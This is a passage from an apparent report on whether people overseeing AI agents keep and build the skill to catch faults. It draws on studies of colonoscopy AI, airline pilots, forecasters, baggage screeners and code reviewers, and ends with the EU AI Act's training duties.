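In practice, the developer may have even less to go on. If each fault takes a month to discover, the developer learns of only 8 while that version is still in use. Using several models also reduces the number of known failures for each model. In a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 73% of developers matched the model to the difficulty of the task. If the shop's developer divided the work equally between three models with the same failure rate, there would be 4 known failures for each. In the same survey, 38% chose to work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves,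 so they did not find out whether the agent would have succeeded.

A better agent would make learning even harder. If only 1% of its changes were faulty, the developer would see 3 failures per version. The shop would be better off, but the developer would know less about where the remaining faults were likely to be.

The developer could get more feedback in several ways, some more useful than others. Suppose every obvious fault, such as a page that won't load, is discovered, and every subtle one, such as the double refund, is missed. Real faults would not divide so neatly, but the extreme case makes the difference in usefulness easy to see.

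| Change | Obvious faults seen per version | Quiet faults seen per version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 |
| Keep each version for six months | 24 | 0 |
| Share records among five such developers | 60 | 0 |
| Find every fault | 12 | 12 |

Sharing records produces the most examples, but only of faults that would have been discovered anyway. Finding every fault helps most, because it is the only change that shows the developer any quiet ones. It also corrects the developer's estimate of how often the agent fails.

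Thoroughly inspecting every change that looks sound would take a lot of work, though. Over three months, 588 changes look sound but 12 of them are faulty, so the shop would have to inspect 49 changes for every fault it found. It could save much of that work by inspecting only the changes most likely to be faulty. If 100 of the 588 affected payments and contained 10 of the 12 quiet faults, inspecting only those would turn up one fault for every 10 changes. But somebody would first have to suspect that the quiet faults are concentrated in payments, which probably takes some task experience.

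## Does the skill last once agents do the work?

The shop's developer wrote payment software for years before the shop began using the agent. Suppose they then spend two years mostly reviewing the agent's changes, and approve one that can pay a refund twice. They may have lost the ability to find such a fault, which is skill decay. They may still have the ability but have been thinking about something else, which is an attention lapse. Or they may never have learned what can happen when a card processor's reply gets lost, in which case the skill never formed.

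These problems need different remedies. Practice can restore a skill that has faded, but it does little for someone whose mind wanders by the fifteenth review of the day. That person needs fewer reviews or an automatic check. Someone who never had the skill needs to be taught it. Bainbridge expected plant operators to suffer from all three problems, and later studies of doctors and pilots suggest which are most likely, though they rarely distinguish clearly between them.

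### Doctors who worked without the AI again

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

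The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

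The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience, so they had certainly formed the skill. Decay isn't a very convincing explanation either, because the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without the AI after it arrived. It would be odd for an ability built over decades to fade within months while still in use. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused and motivated when it was off. That would be closer to an attention problem, which could appear quickly.

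The AI may not have caused the drop, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Detection was still lower after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. The biggest drop came at the clinic with the highest starting detection rate, 39.7%, as we would expect if luck had partly raised its earlier rate.

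Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. The difference could be due to chance, but in randomised trials AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. A change in the patients or the pace of work that winter could have lowered detection both with and without the AI. Another explanation, from Budzyń and colleagues, is that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because using it makes doctors worse when it is off.

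In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who use AI may move their effort to other parts of the job, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel lining. They think this shift is harmful only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied in print that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

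A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

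| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish effect might therefore be temporary, which again fits a lapse better than decay.

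The Norwegian result is also compatible with a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a drop of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The AI had not helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it much.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial, describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years. The study covered a single centre, and the research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

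The doctors in the colonoscopy studies still steered the camera and examined the bowel when the AI was on. A developer whose agent writes all the code gets far less practice, so these studies may underestimate the risk of losing skill.

### What airline pilots forgot

As pilots hand over more of their work to automation, some of their abilities seem to survive better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a Boeing 747 simulator. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two still practised with all the automatic aids off.

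The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but largely intact. While approaching the airport area without the autopilot or on-screen steering guidance, they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities and missed 5 of 48 altitudes. The main exception was speed control after an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

The pilots had much more trouble when they lost the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next stage of the route. Nearly all could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon. But 7 of the 16 misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, 6 then failed to fly the published heading, and 3 went below the minimum height. Only one completed the exercise without error. The correct course and heading were on their charts, but many did not keep checking where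 they were and what they had to do next.

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Failed instrument | Pilots who noticed something wrong (of 16) | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| Airspeed indicators | 16 | 15 | 15 |

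The pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong, but they often failed to investigate or to act in time. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, all but one let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

An overseer depends mostly on the abilities that declined. To review the refund change, the developer has to keep track of what the program should be doing at each step and follow up on anything odd. A developer who is out of practice might think the retry code looks strange and still move on to the next file. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work", and so is almost everything a programmer does.

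It is less clear why these abilities were weak. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained until they were proficient and then did not fly for four months. They still controlled the aircraft well, but they got much worse at remembering procedures and at similar mental skills. The experiment is good evidence of decay because the researchers knew how well the pilots had performed before the break.

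Casner's pilots took only one test, and some of their errors may have been lapses of attention. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (r = 0.76).

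Casner and colleagues think that pilots who daydream while the automation flies lose their skills through disuse. But the same pilots may simply have been less attentive in the simulator. The experiment had 16 people and no earlier test to compare with, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Pilots who at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings handled the instrument failures no better than the others, perhaps because their airlines kept having them practise the same few familiar failures.

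### Forecasters and computer guidance

Weather forecasters have worked with automated predictions for longer than people in most professions. Leonard Snellman, who headed the scientific services division of the US National Weather Service's western region, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that automation might ruin their judgement. He accepted that it was useful but objected to how some people wanted to use it. He thought forecasters who only adjusted the computer's guidance or passed it on would stop analysing the weather and follow the guidance blindly, which he called "meteorological cancer". Combining people and computers had made forecasts more accurate at first, but he expected those gains to disappear.

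*National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary* (Cooley, Zbar and colleagues) compares the Weather Service's local forecasters with the central guidance they received from April 1973 to March 1978. Across the country, local forecasters still predicted temperature and precipitation better than the guidance did, but their lead had generally shrunk.

Both sets of forecasts had gradually improved over those years, so the forecasters' shrinking lead over the guidance does not by itself show the decline Snellman feared. Suppose the guidance's average error falls from 5 degrees to 4 over a few years, while the forecaster's falls from 4.5 to 3.8. The forecaster's lead has shrunk from 0.5 degrees to 0.2, even though the forecaster has become more accurate.

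The improvement doesn't prove that forecasters kept their skill either, because someone who copies better guidance will also produce better forecasts. To test their skill, the Weather Service would have had to ask forecasters to work without seeing the guidance. The figures also stop about a year after Snellman's warning, which is too soon to test a prediction of slow decline.

The shop could misread its own records in the same way. If the developer corrects a better agent less often, the drop in corrections doesn't show whether the developer could still find a double refund.

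### Missile crews and trainee doctors

Experience does not prevent failures if people practised the wrong thing. The Patriot is a highly automated US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and the crews responsible for supervising it had not built it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The think tank CNAS (2017) attributes this to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

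John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with the Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticises training that drilled crews in routine and neglected their judgement. Drills can teach a crew to carry out the right steps quickly, but they give little practice in deciding whether to trust the system's output. If Hawley is right, the crews lacked judgement because they had never had the chance to develop it, not because it had decayed, and repeating the same drills more often would not have helped.

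*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how armed forces buy systems and develop software. Its four cases include the Patriot and the USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

Both explanations can be true, since poor design makes good judgement harder and is more dangerous when crews have weak judgement. But an organisation that blames only its crews may spend money on training even though the screen doesn't show them what they need to know.

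Working with AI from the start doesn't always prevent a skill from forming. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better on quality measures in their later examinations than doctors who had learned without it. The study included only six doctors and didn't assign them to the groups at random, so the AI may not have been the reason for the difference.

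The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study, by contrast, learned less about a new library when they had an AI assistant. Trainees may learn more from colonoscopy AI because it points out something they are already looking at, whereas a coding assistant can give developers a finished solution before they have thought about the problem.

### What engineers say they do less

Software engineers report that they now do less of some activities that could help maintain their judgement. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, surveyed 48 people between June and September 2026. Of these, 33 were software engineers and most of the others were students. Respondents rated how well 26 statements described them when they programmed with and without AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

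| Statement, shortened | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I break large problems into smaller parts before writing code | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| I step through code with a debugger | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| I search documentation or forums | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| I review other developers' code | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.2 | 4.0 |

A debugger lets a programmer run code one step at a time and see what changes, which makes it useful for finding out how a customer could get two refunds. Breaking a problem into parts resembles the pilots' task of knowing where they are and what comes next. It is also part of directing an agent, since the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed divided jobs up before handing them over. Engineers who break problems down less often may lose some of their ability to plan an agent's work.

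But the survey measures what people say about their work, not how skilled they are. Respondents rated programming with and without AI side by side and partly from memory, so nostalgia may have influenced their answers. Mali and colleagues did not define programming with AI, which could mean anything from accepting suggested lines to directing an agent. Answers also varied a lot around the averages. For breaking problems into parts, 21 people gave a lower rating with AI, 21 gave the same rating and 6 gave a higher one.

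The last row of the table is more reassuring. People said they still found and fixed bugs about as much as before, even though they used debuggers less. But the survey did not ask whether they worked out the causes themselves or pasted the errors into a chat window and waited. Working out the causes is the kind of practice that may have helped the people without AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, and pasting in errors probably isn't.

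### Finding out which problem a developer has

The shop could find out more by testing the developer than by asking them. Before the agent takes over, it could plant 20 faults in ordinary code reviews and count how many the developer finds. Two years later it could repeat this with new faults of similar difficulty. It could also set a short exercise, in which the developer knows that some pieces of code contain faults and has plenty of time to look. These invented results show what each problem might look like:

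| Problem | Faults found before the agent (of 20) | In ordinary reviews two years later | In the exercise two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention lapses | 16 | 8 | 15 |
| Skill decay | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Skill never formed | 8 | 8 | 9 |

All three developers find 8 faults in their ordinary reviews, so the shop could not tell them apart by those reviews. The exercise would identify the developer who can still find the faults but isn't looking closely enough. It should also include code without faults, so that the shop can count false alarms.

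Real results would be harder to interpret, since one person can have all three problems and a hurried reviewer may look like an inattentive one. The shop also has to run the first test before the developer stops writing code. If it waits two years, it won't be able to tell whether a developer who fails has lost the skill or never had it.

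## Which kinds of training improve oversight?

If the shop finds that its developer never learned to spot a fault like the double refund, it has to decide what kind of training to pay for. Some training tries to get people to check an AI system more often, while other training teaches them where the system tends to fail or what a fault looks like. A developer who checks every change but doesn't know what can happen when the card processor's reply gets lost will still approve the change that causes the double refund.

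Researchers have tested all of these approaches, but mostly with systems much simpler than an AI agent.

### Seeing the system fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether people watch a system more closely after seeing it fail. They had 24 engineering students run the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft, and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. In a four-hour session, the students first practised finding and managing faults by hand. On another day, they learned to use an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested what to do.

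The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the other half. The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly but missed the 10th and the 13th, and it gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

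| Mistake | Only warned | Warned and saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

The students who had received only the warning did much better the second time. They seem to have learned something from overlooking one fault that they had not learned from the warning.

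But seeing the aid miss faults did not make students more careful about its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust only the specific function that failed, so training would have to include every important kind of failure. A developer who has seen an agent break the build may watch for broken builds and still believe the agent when it claims to have read every file.

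*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with the same simulated spacecraft and 88 students. The researchers also warned everyone to check the aid. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. Only 11 people made the mistake, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

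Five of those 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A rule that developers must open every file would not prevent this kind of mistake.

Both experiments tested people within hours of the failure, so they can't show whether the extra care lasts for weeks. The students had also learned to diagnose faults by hand, and Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only those who passed a test of that skill. They therefore had task experience, and they learned from the failures when to use it. Someone who has never worked on payments might become just as suspicious of the refund change but be unable to find anything wrong with it.

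*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. These results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Seeing the aid fail made some mistakes much rarer, but about three quarters of the students who had seen it miss faults still accepted its wrong diagnosis.

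### Why a warning does less

A general warning that a system can fail, with no detail about when or how, gives people little idea what to look for. Each correct answer also makes the warning seem less important. Reichenbach and colleagues followed students for two hours as they used a diagnostic aid. Among students who had not seen the aid fail, trust rose over the first three half-hour periods, then dropped sharply after the first wrong diagnosis. Among those who saw a failure at the start, trust fell at once and took about an hour of correct diagnoses to recover, though it never reached the other group's level.

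Neither experiment included people who got no warning, so the warnings may still have helped everyone a little. A specific warning can work well, as it did when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told people that an apartment had an unusual layout. But someone had to know in advance which apartments were unusual.

Courses in AI literacy go further than a warning by teaching how AI systems work and how to use them sensibly. Doctors can still follow wrong advice after such a course, as a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues shows. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed about 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

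The trial shows that 20 hours of general training were not enough to protect doctors from bad advice, even in their own profession. It can't show whether the training helped, because all of the doctors had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

### Learning where a system fails

Instead of telling people that an AI system can fail, a trainer can show them which cases it gets wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way to choose a few examples that teach this as efficiently as possible. The method has four steps:

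1. For each past case with a known answer, work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. This gives the better decision for that case, which is either to rely on the AI or to ignore it.
2. Estimate what the person would decide without any training.
3. For each case that could serve as a lesson, predict how training on it would change the person's decisions. The method assumes that people treat a new case like the similar lessons they remember and otherwise follow their old habits.
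4. Choose the lesson that would prevent the most mistakes, then repeat the search for the next one.

A lesson must also not mislead. In the version the researchers tested on people, all cases close enough for a lesson to apply had to have the same best decision. For the refund job, a good lesson might be that the agent's changes to the staff screen are usually safe, but its calls to the card processor need a careful check.

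Choosing one lesson at a time may not give the best possible set, but the researchers proved a limit on how much worse it can be. If people learn in the way the method assumes, then

mistakes with the chosen lessons ≤ 0.63 × mistakes with the best lessons + 0.37 × mistakes with no lessons

Suppose an untrained person would make 100 mistakes, and the best possible set of nine lessons would reduce this to 40. The nine lessons the method chooses would leave at most about 62 mistakes.

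To test the method, Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 people online to answer questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The taught group worked through nine examples. For each one, they answered the question, saw whether they and the AI were right, compared two related examples, and wrote down a rule. The table shows scores on 15 new questions, from 0 to 100, based on how closely an answer matches the correct one.

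| Questions | Taught group | Untaught group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58 | 58 |
| Those that people answered themselves | 68 | 58 |
| Those that people left to the AI | 51 | 58 |

The lessons did not improve the overall score. But the untaught group had an advantage because, unlike the taught group, they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Only 25 of the 50 people in the taught group wrote down the right rules, such as that the AI was bad at a certain topic. These 25 scored 63, compared with 54 for the rest of the group. They may have been more careful to begin with, so the rules may not explain all of the difference. On the few test questions about topics the lessons had not covered, the taught group scored 71 and the untaught group 73, so there is no sign that the benefit spread to new topics.

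### Rules instead of examples

Half of the people had failed to work out the rules from examples, so *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a computer to write the rules instead. In the main task, participants decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. An AI system gave them its answer and its confidence, and drew a box around any light it found.

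The researchers first recorded how 25 people did the task with and without the AI. A program then turned each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs had similar lists. It used these lists to find groups of similar photographs in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. It kept a group only if it was neither too small nor too large and better decisions about when to rely on the AI would prevent enough mistakes.

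A language model then described each group. It first described one group as "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather." The program looked for a photograph outside the group that fitted this description and one inside the group that fitted it badly. The photograph from outside the group showed a busy city street at night, so the language model changed the description to say that the road had little traffic.

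Each lesson began with a photograph. The person gave an answer, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then saw the rule for that group with more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. About 50 people took part in each condition, and each judged 20 photographs.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% |
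| People with the AI after lessons with rules | 82.6% |
| People with the AI after simpler lessons without rules | 80.4% |
| People with the AI and advice on each photograph about whether to rely on it | 81.4% |
| People with the AI, after lessons with rules, and with advice on each photograph | 79.9% |

Only the lessons with rules, given without further advice, led to a statistically significant improvement over simply using the AI. This is good evidence that a short course can help people work with a system they did not build. It is less clear that the rules caused the improvement. The simpler lessons, which used a different method to choose the groups and gave people only practice and feedback, worked almost as well. The 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson could easily be due to chance.

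The lessons did not help with a second task, in which people answered exam questions with GPT-3.5. People got 74.4% right after the lessons and 75.0% without them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. People got only 53% right on their own, compared with 73% for the AI, so they may have had little to gain from learning when to ignore it. GPT-3.5 also often wrote in its explanation that it could not answer a question, so people could already tell when to be careful.

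In both tasks, people with and without the lessons saw a summary of how the AI worked and how accurate it was. The road photographs in the test were new, but the AI and the task were the same as in training. A new version of an agent could make the rules wrong, as Bansal and colleagues found when they changed where their adviser Marvin made its mistakes. The method also needs many past cases with known answers. The shop has plenty of past changes but doesn't know which contain quiet faults.

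### Hundreds of cases with immediate answers

Airport screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of bags. Most bags contain none, and screeners rarely find out what they have missed, so they learn little from ordinary work. Many therefore practise on a computer program that shows one bag after another and tells them immediately whether they were right.

*Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners* followed 97 screeners at a European airport who used a computer-based training program for about eight months. Each screener was meant to do at least one 20-minute session a week. They took a test at the start, halfway through and at the end. They became substantially better at detecting threats, and also faster at recognising them. However, all 97 took the training, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating the test or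 from ordinary work.

Screeners improved most at detecting homemade bombs. Most people already know roughly what a gun looks like, but few have seen a bomb in an X-ray image. At two other airports, screeners who started out much worse at finding bombs than guns could find both equally well after several months of practice. The improvement also carried over to items not used in the training. The double refund is more like the bomb, because a reviewer may have to see several unsafe retries before recognising the next one, whereas anyone can see that a page fails to load.

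Baggage screening provides some of the best evidence that people can learn to find faults without making the thing they inspect. Screening is simpler than reviewing code, though, because screeners can often recognise a threat by its shape. A code reviewer has to work out what the code does to discover, for example, that a retry will pay a customer twice.

Doctors in training learn to read X-rays in a similar way. In *How much practice is enough?* (2011), doctors training in pediatrics worked through 234 cases. For each case, they read a brief summary, looked at three X-rays of the ankle, and decided whether the X-rays were normal. The researchers plotted each trainee's results case by case as a learning curve.

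The curves showed no clear pattern for about the first 20 cases. The trainees learned fastest between cases 21 and 50, when their hit rate rose from 0.50 to 0.54. (Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity", which has a different meaning in signal detection theory.) They learned more slowly after that but were still improving at the end, when their hit rate was 0.60. These figures are cumulative, so early misses pull them down, and the trainees were probably doing better than 0.60 by the last cases. But the hit rate may have risen only because the trainees became more willing to call an ankle abnormal.

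Complete beginners can learn from such practice too. Xu, Rourke, Robinson and Tanaka showed undergraduates 100 images and told them after each answer whether the image showed a melanoma, a kind of skin cancer. When the students later judged new images, they raised 19% fewer false alarms than before the practice.

The learning curves suggest that the shop's developer would need far more practice than everyday work provides. In the earlier example, only 12 of the agent's failures were discovered in three months. Reviewing a set of 200 old changes with known faults would give the developer more experience of failures in a few days. But somebody who understands payments would have to assemble the set, and reading a change to payment code takes much longer than looking at an ankle.

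### Planting faults in live work

Practice on a computer doesn't help a screener whose attention wanders on the job. Many airports therefore also use threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag during live work. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe it as a way to measure how well screeners detect threats.

Planting artificial threats in airport screening might train screeners as well as measure their performance. The psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested inserting artificial signals to make radar operators and factory inspectors more efficient. This is plausible because a planted threat has a known answer, so the system can alert the screener to a miss immediately. But an airport that uses planted threats only to measure performance can't tell whether they also improve it. Finding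 out would require comparing screeners who see planted threats with screeners who don't, using a separate test for both groups.

The shop could do something similar. Its developer reviews 200 of the agent's changes a month. If a colleague planted a fault in 5% of them, the developer would review 30 faulty changes in three months. The colleague could also choose quiet faults, which the developer would otherwise never hear about. If the developer found 24 of the 30, the shop could estimate the developer's hit rate at 80%, give or take about 14 percentage points.

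Planting faults has some risks. The shop would have to remove every planted fault before the code went live, including the ones the developer missed. The colleague's faults may also differ from the mistakes the agent makes, so the developer could become good at spotting the colleague's style instead of the agent's mistakes. And a developer who expects planted faults may just object to more changes, so the shop would also need to count false alarms.

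### Learning to find the faulty line

A code reviewer has to locate a fault as well as sense that something is wrong. *Context-Specific Instruction* (Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova, 2025) tested how to teach beginners to find the exact line that causes a fault. Forty-four computer science students, in four groups of 11, searched for faults in programs of about 160 to 4,000 lines. Each program ran without crashing but gave a wrong result because of a single faulty statement.

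In every session, people practised on one program and were then tested on another. One group practised without instructions. A second group got three general steps, starting with getting an overview of the code. A third group got more detailed steps, such as starting where the program starts and tracing what happens from there. The fourth group got those steps applied to the practice program, with the files and lines to look at. Nobody had instructions during the test.

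| Measure | Instructions about the actual program | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found the fault before any practice | 30% | about 30% to 40% |
| Found the fault in the first test after practice | 80% | 20% to 44% |
| Found the fault after a three-week break | 80% | 38% to 44% |
| Average time in the test after the break | 14 minutes | 22 to 31 minutes |

The students looked at a new program each time, so those in the fourth group seem to have learned a method they could use elsewhere. This suggests that a shop could train reviewers by having an experienced payments developer walk a newcomer through a few old changes, explaining where to start and which calls to follow.

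But the study is small, and its evidence that the skill lasts is weaker than it looks. The paper's summary says that the fourth group did significantly better after the break, but the differences between pairs of groups were not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for making several comparisons. The students also did another practice task, with their usual instructions, just before the final test, so the test shows how well they did after a reminder, not how much they remembered after three weeks without one.

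The group without instructions also practiced with feedback. The researchers showed these students where the fault was after the first practice program, and later practice sessions had the same format. The students found the fault 36% of the time at the start and 38% at the end. This suggests that when each case takes half an hour, people learn faster if somebody shows them how to look. Prediction with feedback may still be enough with more practice, since these students had only five practice programs, while the trainee doctors saw 234 cases.

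The students knew that every program contained exactly one fault, whereas an overseer doesn't know whether there is a fault to find, and most of the time there isn't. The study therefore can't show whether the training would make reviewers raise more false alarms about sound code.

### Learning to give better odds

An overseer also has to predict which changes deserve a close look. The largest test of training in prediction comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Thousands of volunteers predicted political and economic events in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the researchers used the Brier score to measure their accuracy.

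The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a course that took less than an hour. The course taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before and to combine different estimates. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that people who took the course had Brier scores between 6% and 11% better than those of people who did not, in each of four yearly tournaments. Practice also improved their predictions.

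The effect is small for any one person. In the earlier example, the developer who predicted four of the agent's changes scored 0.225. A 10% improvement would lower this to about 0.20, which is still worse than 0.1875, the score for giving every change a 75% chance. But the course was short, and the effect lasted for months on questions the training had not covered. Few of the other methods have passed such a demanding test of transfer.

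The project could score its forecasters reliably because everybody eventually finds out who won an election, but an agent's less obvious mistakes may never be discovered. The course could teach the developer to start from the agent's usual failure rate, but not that retries after a lost reply are risky.

### No tests yet on overseers of agents

No trial published up to October 2026 appears to have tested whether training people to oversee AI agents helps them catch more faults. The closest evidence comes from people who used an AI system that gave one answer at a time, or from students who looked for faults in code that no agent had written. An agent's work is harder to judge because a mistake in an early step may not matter until several steps later, and because the agent writes its own account of what it did.

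A useful trial would therefore have to test people on an agent's real work, including both sound and faulty changes, to measure how well they tell the two apart. It would also have to retest them after a few weeks and after an update to the agent. If it included both payments developers and people who have never written code, it could show whether training can replace task experience or only adds to it.

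### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act already calls for overseers to have some training. Article 14 binds companies that develop high-risk systems and, among other things, calls for overseers of those systems to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, covers AI systems more widely and requires companies that develop or use them to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy.

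These duties depend on what an agent is used for. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act does not define agents. An agent that ranks job applicants is a high-risk system, so its overseer must meet the standard in Article 26. They do not list coding agents as high-risk, and they list customer service agents that issue refunds only if those agents become part of decisions about credit or insurance. The shop's developer is therefore probably outside Article 26, even though a mistake could be expensive.

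The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has delayed the stricter duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. The European Commission had also proposed replacing the duty in Article 4 with a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy, so companies should check the amended wording before relying on the 2024 text.

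Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act specifies how to train an overseer or how many faults a competent one should catch. More detail may come from technical standards, including one on human oversight, that European standards bodies aim to finish by the end of 2026. But Nannini and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, expects the standards to leave some of the risks from agents unaddressed.

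This leaves a gap between what the law requires and what the experiments support. A company could try to meet the requirements with a course that explains automation bias and warns people to be careful. The students in the spacecraft experiments received a similar warning, and many still made the mistakes it was meant to prevent. Practice with real failures worked better, at least for the kinds of failure people had already seen. A company that uses an agent to rank applicants could plant some unfair rankings, check whether its overseers notice them, and improve the training if they don't. Article 26 will apply to the company from December 2027.

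## Which workflow designs keep people learning?

After a training course, the shop's developer goes back to reviewing about fifty of the agent's changes a week. The developer may forget what the course taught unless this work provides some practice. Researchers have proposed many ways to build practice into daily work, but they have tested only a few, and mostly on people who were not overseeing an agent.

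### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

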